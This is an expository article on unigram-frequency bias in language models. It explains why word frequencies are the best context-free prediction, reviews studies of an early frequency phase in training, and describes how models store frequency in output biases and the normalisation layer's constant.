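# Unigram-frequency bias in language models: how it arises, where it is stored and when context overrides it

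## Word frequency as the best guess when the context is unknown

Unigram-frequency bias is a language model's tendency to favour common words because they are common, regardless of the preceding text. A "unigram" is a single word or word piece counted on its own. The bias is strongest early in training, when a model's predictions are close to the overall word frequencies. Because of how language models are scored, these frequencies are the best available prediction when the context is unknown.

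### From text to probabilities

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. The standard architecture for large models is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, present mainly as a left-to-right model that predicts each token from the ones before it. At each position in the text, a transformer has a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer updates this vector, using attention to bring in information from earlier positions.

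The last steps turn the vector into probabilities. A final normalisation layer rescales the hidden state. The unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights per token, then gives each token a score, its logit: the network multiplies the row with the hidden state entry by entry and adds up the products. Some models also add an output bias, a learned constant for each token that stays the same in every context. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that all the results are positive and sum to one:

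p(w | c) = exp(u_w · h + b_w) / Σ_v exp(u_v · h + b_v)

Here c is the context, h the rescaled hidden state, u_w the row of the unembedding matrix for token w, and b_w that token's output bias. The sum in the denominator runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. A token whose logit is 0.69 higher than another's gets about twice the probability.

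During training, the network receives a penalty at each position equal to the surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a probability of one half gives a surprisal of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 and one eighth gives 3. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The average surprisal over the text is the cross-entropy loss, which training lowers through many small changes to the network's weights. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) write the same loss as an average of each word's mean surprisal, weighted by that word's share of the text, so common words account for most of the total weight.

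### How uneven word frequencies are

That weighting matters because some words are far more common than others. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, and the third a third as often. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) describes the law as holding approximately in almost all languages. It is named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who described it in the 1930s, though Jean-Baptiste Estoup had published the pattern in 1916. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of slightly over a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. Given the count for "the", the law would predict about 35,000 for "of" and 23,300 for "and".

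Zipf's law fits only loosely, as the figure for "and" suggests. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 English books from Project Gutenberg, and the most successful version fitted just over 40% of them by a formal statistical test. The exact curve is unimportant here because the argument depends on how much of a text a few tokens make up.

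In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) measured this in English Wikipedia, using the tokenizers of four open models. For comparison, the right-hand column below gives the shares that an exact Zipf's law would produce in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Tokens, by frequency rank | Share of English Wikipedia (Gupta and colleagues) | Share under an exact Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|
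| 1–10 | 23–25% | 26% |
| 11–100 | 16–20% | 20% |
| 101–1,000 | 16–21% | 20% |
| all others | 35–40% | 34% |

Ten tokens thus make up about a quarter of the text, and the many thousands ranked below the top thousand make up little more than a third. Whole words follow a similar pattern. Chung and Kim found that the 2,500 most common words account for 74.4% of all words in FineWeb-Edu and 75.5% in OpenWebText, two collections of web text. The tail of rare words is extremely long. In a 175-gigabyte English corpus, *Tokenization with Split Trees* (2026) counted 58,469,075 distinct pretokens (the word-like chunks into which software cuts text before tokenizing it). The most common 700,000 of them, about 1.2%, accounted for 99.01% of all occurrences.

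The most frequent words are much the same across training corpora. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a survey of large training corpora, found that stop words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of") and punctuation marks ranked highest in all of them, with some differences in order. The lists of the 2,500 most frequent words in FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText overlap by nearly 75%.

The unigram distribution gives each token's share of a training text, which is the token's count divided by the total number of tokens.

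### The best prediction without context

Suppose that a predictor cannot see the context at all. It has to output one and the same distribution, q, at every position. Word w turns up at a fraction p(w) of the positions and costs −log q(w) each time, so the expected loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

Adding and subtracting log p(w) inside the sum splits this into two parts:

L(q) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

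The left-hand sum is the entropy of the unigram distribution, which depends only on the text, not on the predictor. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, the extra loss from using q when the true frequencies are p. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Putting x = q(w)/p(w) and averaging over the words gives Σ p(w) ln [q(w)/p(w)] ≤ Σ q(w) − Σ p(w) = 0, and the left side is minus the KL divergence in nats. The extra loss is zero only when q equals p for every word.

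So without context, the usual training loss has a single minimum, at the unigram distribution. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) starts from this result. Here, the frequency baseline means predicting the unigram distribution.

Suppose a language has four words, with frequencies 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. A predictor with no information, not even the frequencies, can assign each word a probability of 0.25, which gives a loss of 2 bits on every word. The frequency baseline has a loss of 1 bit on the most common word, 2 bits on the next and 3 bits on each of the two rare ones, so its average loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. This average is the entropy of the word distribution. Uniform guessing exceeds it by 0.25 bits, which is the KL divergence of the word frequencies from the uniform distribution.

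The reduction is far larger in a realistic vocabulary. For 50,000 tokens that follow Zipf's law exactly, uniform guessing gives a cross-entropy of 15.6 bits per token, and the frequency baseline gives 10.9. Knowing the frequencies alone therefore removes nearly a third of the loss. A small transformer that Chung and Kim trained on FineWeb-Edu, with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, reached a loss of about 3.18 nats, or 4.6 bits, per word. Because this figure is for words of real text rather than idealised tokens, the comparison gives only the order of magnitude of what context adds.

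The best word frequencies to use depend on the text being predicted. If a predictor takes its frequencies from one collection and is tested on another, its average loss is the new text's entropy plus the KL divergence between the two. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to compare training corpora with benchmark tests. The paper's language models, trained from scratch on different corpora, tended to score higher on a benchmark when their training text had word frequencies closer to the benchmark's. Corpora also differ in genre and quality, so this comparison alone does not show that word frequency caused the higher scores.

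### The whole distribution or the commonest word

Meister and colleagues write that someone who does not know a language does best to predict each word according to its frequency. This corrects their previous sentence, which says to name the most frequent word, such as *the* in English. Always naming the most frequent word maximizes expected accuracy, while giving each word a probability equal to its frequency minimizes expected cross-entropy.

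Without context, guessing the most common word gives the best chance of being right. In the four-word language, that guess is right half the time, whereas a guess drawn at random from the unigram distribution is right only 34% of the time. Gupta and colleagues similarly point out that, without information about the preceding text, picking from the ten most common tokens gives a better chance of being right than picking from any other ten.

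Without context, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the word frequencies. A predictor that put all its probability on the most common word would incur an infinite loss if any other word appeared. One that put 0.97 on the most common word and 0.01 on each of the others would still have an average loss of 3.34 bits, much worse than uniform guessing. Training on cross-entropy therefore pushes language models to learn the frequencies of all words, including rare ones.

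A model's visible output may not show whether the model is at the frequency baseline. If a program always prints the most probable token, a model at the baseline will repeat one token endlessly, even though it gives that token a probability of only a few per cent. Identifying the baseline therefore requires comparing the model's full distribution with the unigram distribution, and KL divergence is the natural measure for this.

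### Splitting a prediction into frequency and context

Once a model can use context, frequency does not drop out of its predictions. For any word w and context c,

log p(w | c) = log p(w) + log [p(w | c) / p(w)]

This equation always holds because the two log p(w) terms cancel. The first term, the frequency part, is the same in every context. The second term, the context part, is positive when the context makes the word more likely than usual and negative when it makes the word less likely. Information theorists call this second term pointwise mutual information.

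Take the four-word language again, in a context where the third word has probability 0.8 and the others have 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. In bits:

| Word | Frequency | Probability in context | Frequency part | Context part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.00 | −2.32 | −3.32 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −2.00 | −2.32 | −4.32 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.8 | −3.00 | +2.68 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −1.32 | −4.32 |

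The context cuts the probabilities of words 1 and 2 to a fifth of their usual values. Word 1 is still twice as likely as word 2, only because it is twice as common overall. Word 4 is rarer than word 2, but the context lowers its probability by a smaller factor, so the two end up equally likely.

In this context, the frequency baseline does worse than uniform guessing. It gives the likely third word a probability of only 0.125, and its average loss is 2.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for uniform guessing and 1.02 bits for a predictor that knew the true probabilities. The baseline is optimal over the text as a whole but can be poor at any one position. The context part equals the amount by which a predictor that used context perfectly would beat the baseline, averaged over all positions.

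Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, apply the identity to real words. They work with surprisals, so the context part is subtracted from the frequency part. After "The soup was seasoned with", the multilingual language model mGPT gives "salt" a surprisal of 2.96 and "coriander" 8.58. Without context, the surprisals are 14.62 and 20.10, based on a standard database of word frequencies. The context parts are therefore 11.66 and 11.52. On these figures, the context raises the probability of both words by about the same factor, and "salt" is more probable because it is the more common word.

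The conclusion depends on where the frequencies come from. When Hopton and colleagues estimated them from mGPT itself, by sampling text from the model and averaging its predictions, the surprisals without context rose to 19.63 and 31.52 and the context parts to 16.67 and 22.94, so the sentence now seemed to favour "coriander" much more strongly. Part of the change may be peculiar to this model, whose samples lean towards Hebrew, Greek and Russian and so make English words look rare. But the identity always describes a single distribution, so taking the frequencies from one source and the contextual probabilities from another can change how much of the surprisal is attributed to each part.

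### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has three uses in this field, and they are easy to confuse.

In a neural network, a bias is a learned constant that a layer adds regardless of its input, such as the output bias b_w in the softmax formula. Meister and colleagues point out that the exponential of a sum is a product, so the formula multiplies a factor that depends on the context by one that does not, and the second factor looks like a natural place for the unigram distribution. In the four-word language, output biases of 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0 would reproduce the frequency baseline if the hidden state contributed nothing. But output biases may carry no information about frequency, and a network without them can still reach the frequency baseline through its other weights.

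"Bias" can also mean the network's tendency early in training to favor common words, when its predictions follow the frequency baseline. This is not a mistake, given the information the network can use at that stage.

Frequency overweighting, by contrast, is an error in which a model uses context but still gives common tokens more probability than the context warrants. Meister and colleagues, citing work from 2021, mention that language models tend to select high-frequency tokens even where they do not fit. A high probability for "the" is not by itself evidence of overweighting, because "the" is often the right prediction and every correct prediction includes the frequency part at its proper weight.

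Suppose a model in the four-word example gives the frequency part a weight of 1.5 instead of the correct 1, and the context part a weight of 1. After softmax, the probability of the most common word rises from 0.10 to 0.18, and that of the third word falls from 0.80 to 0.71. The most common word's probability is now more than 75% too high, but the expected loss in this context rises by only 0.04 bits, from 1.02 to 1.06. A model can therefore have a loss close to the optimum and still noticeably overweight common words.

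## The first measurements of a frequency phase in training, 2021–2022

The unigram distribution is the best prediction without context, but a network could in principle use context from its first steps and never predict that distribution. To find out, researchers save copies of a network as it trains, called checkpoints, and compare the predictions at each checkpoint with simple word counts. The frequency phase is the early period, if there is one, in which the predictions come closest to the unigram distribution.

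### Early signs in recurrent networks

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. The best-known type is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict single characters in *War and Peace* and in the source code of Linux. They followed one LSTM through its first three passes over the training text and compared it with small reference networks whose input was only the last one, two, three or more characters. The LSTM's predictions were closest to those of the one-character network in the first few iterations, then to those of the two-, three- and four-character networks in turn.

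A network that predicts from one preceding character is already a bigram model. The comparison therefore had no baseline of raw character frequencies and would not have shown a phase in which the network matched them.

Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017), in *Do neural nets learn statistical laws behind natural language?*, counted the words in text that a character-level LSTM generated after training on Shakespeare. After 1% of the training text, the frequency curves for single words and word pairs already had roughly the right shape, while the curve for five-word sequences took about half of the text. But these curves plot frequency against rank, so they don't show which words are common. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii point out that even random typing produces a similar curve.

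Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) found a more direct sign in machine translation. *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering* tracks the translations an English–Russian transformer produced during training. For the first 500 steps, every token in them was one of the ten most frequent, and for a while after that, every token came from the top 50. The output progressed from repeated single tokens to frequent pairs and triples, then to longer stock phrases. However, these translations show only the transformer's highest-scoring outputs, and a network can give common tokens the highest probabilities without giving every other token a probability that matches its frequency.

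### Four models and 208 checkpoints

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, compared whole distributions. They were mainly interested in how language models and children differ in learning words, and they trained two LSTMs and two transformers from scratch. One transformer was modelled on GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and the other on BERT, which fills in a hidden token from the text on both sides.

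| Model | Context it can see | Parameters | Final loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | preceding text | 37 million | 5.8 |
| GPT-2 type | preceding text | 108 million | 4.9 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | both sides | 51 million | 3.2 |
| BERT type | both sides | 109 million | 2.8 |

All four models trained for a million steps on the same 25.6 million pairs of sentences from books and Wikipedia. Chang and Bergen tested each model at 208 checkpoints, spaced every 100 steps up to step 1,000, every 500 up to step 10,000, every 1,000 up to step 100,000 and every 10,000 after that. Evenly spaced checkpoints could have missed a short phase at the start.

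They also followed 611 words from a standard questionnaire on which parents mark the words their child uses. For each word, they collected up to 512 occurrences in text held back from training and averaged the model's surprisal over them at every checkpoint. The average for every word started at about 14.9 bits, the surprisal of a uniform guess among the 30,004 tokens in the vocabulary.

### Why "lollipop" became harder to predict

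From there, many curves moved towards the surprisal that the word's overall frequency would give. For a common word such as "for", this was an improvement. "Lollipop" is so rare that its unigram surprisal is above 14.9 bits, so the LSTM's surprisal for it rose, and for a time the network predicted the word less well than before training.

This happens to any word that makes up less than one in 30,004 tokens. A word that occurs once in a million tokens has a unigram surprisal of 19.9 bits, so going from uniform guessing to the frequency baseline raises its surprisal by 5 bits. The training loss still falls, as in the four-word language used earlier, because surprisal falls more in total on common words than it rises on rare ones.

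The baseline is worse than chance for most of a vocabulary, as it is for "lollipop". If the 30,004 tokens followed an exact Zipf's law, only the 2,756 most common would have a frequency above chance, one in 30,004. The remaining nine-tenths of the vocabulary would make up 22% of the text.

Chang and Bergen measured the probability of "lollipop" only where it was the correct next word. That probability fell at first because the network was matching word frequencies, moving probability to common words everywhere, including places where "lollipop" came next. If the network had been gradually learning each word's contexts instead, the probability should have risen from the beginning.

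### Unigrams, then bigrams, then finer predictions

To test this on the whole vocabulary, Chang and Bergen used 16,000 sequences to compute the average KL divergence between the model's predictions and four reference distributions at each checkpoint. The references were the uniform, unigram and bigram distributions, and a "true" distribution with all its probability on the token that actually occurred. Divergence from the "true" distribution is the ordinary loss in bits.

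In all four models, the predictions first approached the unigram distribution and then moved away from it, while the loss kept falling. The effect was strongest in the two LSTMs. Chang and Bergen argue that the later departure shows that the early approach was more than a by-product of better predictions, but this does not quite follow. A network going straight from uniform guesses to good contextual predictions could also come nearer to the unigram distribution for a while, since it would favour common words on average before its predictions became sharp. Such a network should not get worse at predicting "lollipop" where the word belongs, so the curve for that word adds useful evidence to the averages.

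Chang and Bergen describe the models as having "overfitted" to raw word frequencies. Overfitting usually means learning quirks of the training text that don't carry over to new text, but word frequencies carry over quite well. The problem at this stage was that the models had not yet learned to use context.

The bigram distribution gives each token's probability given the token before it. (For the two bidirectional models, Chang and Bergen used a version that also takes in the following token.) The models' divergence from the bigrams also fell during the frequency phase, but only to roughly the level expected of a model that had learned the unigram frequencies and nothing else. That level is the average divergence between the bigram and unigram distributions, which is 3.86 bits, or 5.88 in the two-sided version. The evidence for bigram learning comes from the next stretch of training, when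 the models moved away from the unigrams but still came closer to the bigrams. They later moved away from the bigrams too, as their predictions took in more of the context.

This order is not surprising for LSTMs, because they read tokens in sequence and have always just read the previous token when they predict the next one. The transformers had no such reason to favour the neighbouring token, because they received word positions only through learned vectors that started out random. Chang and Bergen suggest that the order may come from the word-prediction task itself, an idea that researchers examined in detail from 2024 onwards.

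### When models and children learn a word

Chang and Bergen counted a word as learned when its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance to the lowest value the model reached for it. In the LSTM, chance was 14.9 bits and the lowest surprisal for the word "for" was 4.4 bits, so the halfway mark was about 9.65 bits. For children, they used the age at which half of them produced the word, according to their parents.

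The logarithm of a word's frequency alone explained 91–94% of the variance in when the models learned a word, compared with 1% in children. All four models learned words such as "a", "and", "the" and "with" early, and "giraffe", "popsicle" and "zebra" were among the last. Children began with words like "ball", "daddy" and "woof". They also learned concrete words earlier than abstract ones, an effect absent in the models.

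The definition of learning accounts for part of the figure for the models. A network that had learned only word frequencies would pass the halfway mark for "for" as long as the word made up more than one token in 800, which it does in ordinary English. The most common words can therefore count as learned during the frequency phase, before the network has learned anything about the contexts they appear in. Rare words don't count as learned until the network uses context.

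Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, repeated the comparison with new GPT-2-type models and 262 words. They argue that surprisal measured only where a word occurs does not test whether the model also knows where the word should not appear. With that measure, log-frequency explained 61% of the variance in their models and 0.4% in children. When they measured only at places where the word does not occur, log-frequency explained 6% in the models. The influence of frequency on word learning in a model therefore depends considerably on what counts as learning, although none of their nine measures gave an order of learning much like the children's.

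The figure of 1% understates the effect of frequency in children, because grammatical words such as "if" are very common but are learned late, which hides the effect among other words. When Ficarra and colleagues added log-frequency to a regression that already included concreteness, word length, sentence length and word class, the explained variance in children rose from 36% to 42%. The models and children also had very different input. Chang and Bergen's models trained on 852 million tokens of written text, while the frequencies for children came from 7.5 million tokens of speech addressed to them.

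### Grammar tests that word counts can pass

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, found the same early preference using a different method. They used BLiMP, a set of 67 grammatical challenges with 1,000 sentence pairs each, to test networks during training. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but one contains an error, as in "Galileo had talked to Bell" and the incorrect "This car had talked to Bell". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

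For comparison, Choshen and colleagues ran a unigram model on the same pairs. It scores a sentence by the frequencies of its words and ignores their order. When two sentences are equally long, the words they share cancel out, and the sentence whose remaining words are more common scores higher. The model's accuracy was 100% on 7 of the 67 phenomena, 98.1% on an eighth and 0% on 8 others, while random guessing would give 50%. A preference for certain words is therefore enough to do well on some grammar tests. In one, always choosing "he" or "she" over "himself" or "herself" gives a perfect score.

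These results give a good test of whether a network is relying on frequency, since a network at the frequency baseline should do well on the first eight phenomena and fail all the other eight. Choshen and colleagues' main network was a four-layer version of GPT-2, which they trained from four random starting points. Its scores across the 67 challenges correlated strongly with the unigram model's at first, but the correlation soon dropped. From the outset, it succeeded on 6 of the 8 phenomena that the unigram model handled well and on 4 of the 8 that the unigram model got entirely wrong. On three of the remaining four, it began at 0%, like the unigram model, and improved later.

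The network was thus already using some context while it still resembled the unigram model. Chang and Bergen's results are compatible with this, because the two methods measure different things. KL divergence from the unigram distribution covers the whole vocabulary, and a slight use of context barely changes it. When two sentences are compared, most of the effect of word frequency cancels out, so a small contextual preference can determine which one gets the higher probability. Choshen and colleagues make a similar point about networks early in training, which often generate "the" repeatedly but can still tell some correct sentences from faulty ones. They conclude that the bias towards frequent words appears early and that the network later balances it against context.

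Their results also complicate the step from unigrams to bigrams. Besides n-gram models, which predict from the last few words in order, they trained two altered networks that ignored word order, one using all the preceding words and the other only the last five. Early in training, the normal network resembled these two more than it resembled any n-gram model, but later the n-gram models became the better match. Networks may therefore learn to use nearby words before they learn to use the order of those words. Chang and Bergen had no reference that used the preceding words but ignored their order, so their sequence is only the order among the references they chose.

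### Small models, seen from the outside

The largest model in Chang and Bergen's study had 109 million parameters. Choshen and colleagues relied mostly on their four-layer network and stopped training their one much larger model while its predictions were still poor. Researchers didn't know whether models with billions of parameters go through a frequency phase, or for how long, until they could study published checkpoints of such models.

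The evidence was also correlational. Both teams compared a network's outputs with word statistics, but neither changed the statistics to see whether its outputs would change too. Many others later found the same resemblance, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists eleven studies in which predictions correlate highly with n-gram probabilities, especially early in training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) used a stricter test, changing the text given to the network. It used artificial sequences drawn from unigram or bigram probabilities, and the loss on the unigram sequences reached its lowest point first.

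Neither study from 2021 could identify which weights move predictions toward the unigram distribution. Choshen and colleagues chose to treat networks purely as functions from text to predictions, and noted that two networks can behave alike with completely different parameters. Chang and Bergen also based their curves on output probabilities alone. An output bias, the rows of the unembedding matrix or a constant in the final normalisation layer could each produce the same shift.

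## Word frequency in the constant terms of the output layer, 2007–2023

In some early neural language models, researchers set the output bias from word frequencies before training. Transformers trained without this initialization store very little frequency information in the output bias. BERT and the smaller GPT-2 models store a good deal of it in another constant term, one step before the output bias.

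### Starting the bias at the word counts

Mnih and Hinton (2007), in *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling*, trained networks on news text with a vocabulary of 17,964 words. Each word had a vector of 100 learned numbers. Their log-bilinear model combined the vectors of the last few words into a predicted vector q for the next word. It then scored each candidate word w by comparing the word's own vector r_w with the prediction:

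score(w | c) = r_w · q + r_w · a + b_w

Only q depends on the context. Each word w has its own output bias b_w, and a is a constant vector shared by all words. Before training, Mnih and Hinton set each b_w according to the word's frequency in the training text. They set a to zero and gave the remaining weights small random values.

They had some misgivings about the constant term b_w, because they wanted the model to represent words only by their vectors. They kept it because it sped up early training and did not seem to affect predictions on new text.

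Mnih and Hinton do not give the formula they used. In *Compositional Morphology for Word Representations and Language Modelling*, Botha and Blunsom (2014) started each bias at the logarithm of the word's unigram probability, estimated with Laplace smoothing, which adds one to every count so that no word has a probability of zero. Softmax turns log-probabilities back into probabilities, so if the network's other weights contribute almost nothing at first, it starts at the frequency baseline instead of guessing uniformly. In *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, Mnih and Teh (2012) call the output bias a "base rate" for a word's popularity.

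The technique later fell out of use. Meister and colleagues revived it for transformers after seeing that their translation models, like Chang and Bergen's language models, needed hundreds or thousands of updates to reach the unigram distribution. Developers often count tokens anyway when they build a vocabulary, so using those counts to set the initial constant terms takes almost no extra work.

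### A context distribution times a frequency distribution

Meister and colleagues interpret the two factors in the softmax formula as probability distributions, one that depends on context and comes from the hidden state, and a fixed one that comes from the output bias. The network multiplies each token's two probabilities and rescales the products to sum to one, an arrangement called a product of experts.

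If the bias supplies the unigram distribution, the context distribution must be proportional to each word's correct probability divided by its frequency. In the four-word language from earlier, the frequencies are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If the correct probabilities in some context are 0.1, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.05, the ratios are 0.2, 0.2, 6.4 and 0.4, which rescale to a context distribution of about 0.03, 0.03, 0.89 and 0.06. Words 1 and 2 get the same probability in this distribution because the context reduces both to a fifth of their overall frequency.

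Averaging the two distributions would work much worse. With equal weights, the most common word could never have a probability below 0.25, half its overall frequency, however clearly the context ruled it out. In a product, either distribution can bring a token's probability close to zero. Meister and colleagues prefer the product for this reason.

### Faster learning in translation models

Meister and colleagues tested the idea on machine translation, using transformers with six encoder and six decoder layers. The main experiments covered German–English, Afrikaans–English and Rundi–English, each in both directions. Another German-to-English experiment used a much larger collection of about 4.5 million sentence pairs. For each dataset, they compared a bias set to the log-frequencies, a bias of zero and no bias at all, training each version from five random starting points. Their main measure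 was BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human one.

On five of the six datasets, models that started from the word frequencies reached final scores that Meister and colleagues call "comparable or better". These models also learned faster on five of the six, judging by their average score over the first 20,000 of about 50,000 updates. The evidence for faster learning is stronger, because "comparable or better" includes ties. Faster learning is also less surprising, because these models skip the stage in which the others learn the word frequencies.

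Meister and colleagues also changed the loss for the first part of training so that it rewarded predictions far from the unigram distribution, then switched back to the normal loss. The resulting translations were no better than usual and sometimes worse, so the early preference for common words does not seem to do lasting harm. In a separate experiment, they took the starting frequencies from C4, a large collection of web text, instead of from a small translation dataset. This improved the model's translations of text from a different domain.

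### Removing the bias after training

To find out what the rest of the network had learned, Meister and colleagues removed the output bias from trained German-to-English models and measured the probability each model assigned to the correct token, averaged over tokens of similar frequency. Before the removal, this probability was higher for common tokens, whether the bias had started at zero or at the log-frequencies. The pattern remained after removing a bias that had started at zero, but appeared to reverse after removing one that had started at the log-frequencies, with rare tokens tending to get higher probabilities when they were correct.

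Treating the output as a product of two distributions, one from the bias and one from the hidden state, explains the reversal. Once the bias accounts for frequency, the hidden state only has to supply the factor by which the context changes a word's usual probability. A word that makes up 5% of the text can become at most 20 times more likely than usual, since no probability exceeds one, but a word that occurs once in a million tokens can become up to a million times more likely. Correct rare words therefore tend to get the largest boosts from context. The reversal is good evidence that the bias encoded frequency and the hidden state encoded the effect of context in these models, though Meister and colleagues show it only for one language pair.

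### An output bias that hardly moves

Training could change the output bias in all of these models, but the bias stayed close to its initial value, whether that was the log-frequencies or zero. This held across datasets and random starting points. Yet the models whose bias started at zero passed through a stage in which their predictions matched the unigram distribution, so they must have learned the frequencies in other weights.

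Meister and colleagues do not explain why the bias stays put, but the arithmetic of gradient descent suggests a reason. Suppose the network takes one step on a single example, with learning rate η. For token w, let e be the difference between the correct output (1 if w came next, otherwise 0) and the probability the network gave it. The two routes to the token's logit then change as follows:

- the output bias b_w changes by ηe, which changes the logit by ηe;
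- the row u_w of the unembedding matrix changes by ηe · h, which changes the logit by ηe · |h|².

If the hidden state h has 500 coordinates with a typical size of 1, |h|² is about 500. Updating the row therefore changes the logit about 500 times as much as updating the bias does, and the change carries over to other contexts with similar hidden states. The exact factor does not apply to the models of Meister and colleagues, because they used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's steps. But a row still has hundreds of weights that can move together, whereas the bias is a single weight. Nobody in this line of work has tested the explanation directly.

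### The constant in the final normalisation layer

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found part of the missing frequency information in two families of transformers. They studied two sizes of BERT and all four sizes of GPT-2, from about 124 million parameters to about 1.6 billion. GPT-2 has no output bias at all, but its final normalisation layer contains a constant. The layer receives the last hidden state x, subtracts the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor γ, and adds a learned constant vector b:

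h = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / std(x) + b

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Writing z for everything before the "+ b", the logit of token w becomes

u_w · h = u_w · z + u_w · b

The second term contains no x, so it is the same in every context. The single vector b therefore adds a fixed, token-specific amount to each logit, as an output bias would. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) divides GPT-2's logits in the same way and treats u_w · b as a bias for each token. Mnih and Hinton had used a term of the same form, r_w · a, before 2023, although they started a at zero.

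A model of the four-word language could have a hidden state with two coordinates and a constant vector b = (0.5, 0). If the first coordinates of the four rows in the unembedding matrix are 2.77, 1.39, 0 and 0, then b adds 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0 to the logits. Output biases would need to add the same amounts to reach the frequency baseline.

An output bias can add a different amount to each token's score, but in GPT-2 small, b has only 768 numbers for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it can favour common tokens only if their rows are already similar in some way. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) describes the normalisation layer geometrically: normalisation places the vectors on a sphere, γ stretches the sphere, and b moves its centre away from the origin. If the centre moves towards the rows of common tokens, the shift favours those tokens in every prediction.

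### What changes without the constant

Kobayashi and colleagues ran 5,000 sequences of web text through each model, with and without b. They averaged each model's predictions over all positions and measured the KL divergence between this average and the word frequencies of the training text. Only the unembedding matrix and the softmax come after b, so removing it subtracts u_w · b from each logit and changes nothing else.

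A low divergence here means only that the model predicts common and rare words about as often as they occur. It does not show how much the model uses context. Kobayashi and colleagues averaged the predictions before comparing them with the unigram distribution, whereas Chang and Bergen compared each prediction with it and then averaged the differences. A perfect language model would depart from the unigram distribution in almost every context, yet its predictions would average out to the word frequencies.

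The table gives the results and the rank correlation between each token's fixed addition u_w · b and its frequency. A rank correlation compares only the order of the tokens and equals 1 when the two orders are identical. The last two columns give perplexity (*e* to the power of the average surprisal in nats) on human-written text; lower is better.

| Model | Divergence with b | Divergence without b | Rank correlation of u_w · b with frequency | Perplexity with b | Perplexity without b |
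|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.84 | – | – |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.74 | – | – |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

In every model, removing b lowered the predicted share of common words and raised that of rare ones. In GPT-2 small, the loss rose by 1.8 bits per token, a large increase for a change to 768 of more than 100 million parameters. In GPT-2 XL, it rose by less than 0.1 bits per token.

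BERT helps with the puzzle about the output bias because it has such a term. Removing the output bias raised the divergence only from 0.20 to 0.23 in the base model and from 0.21 to 0.23 in the large one, while removing b nearly doubled it in both. So even in a network whose output bias has a separate number for each token, training put more of the frequency information into b, the shorter vector. This agrees with what Meister and colleagues saw in translation models.

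The rank correlation measures how closely the order of tokens in b matches their order by frequency, not how strongly b affects the output. Halving b would halve the constant added to each token's score but leave the correlation unchanged, because the tokens would stay in the same order. In GPT-2 XL, b has a correlation of 0.70 with token frequency but little effect on the output. GPT-2 medium has a much lower correlation, yet removing its b does more damage.

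### A direction for frequency

The fixed addition u_w · b is large when token w's row has a large component along b. Since b favours common tokens, their rows must tend to have larger components along b than the rows of rare tokens do. Moving the hidden state along this frequency direction therefore raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones. Researchers already knew that words of similar frequency lie near each other in the vector spaces of language models. Kobayashi and colleagues found that b, a learned constant, points along the direction that separates common words from rare ones.

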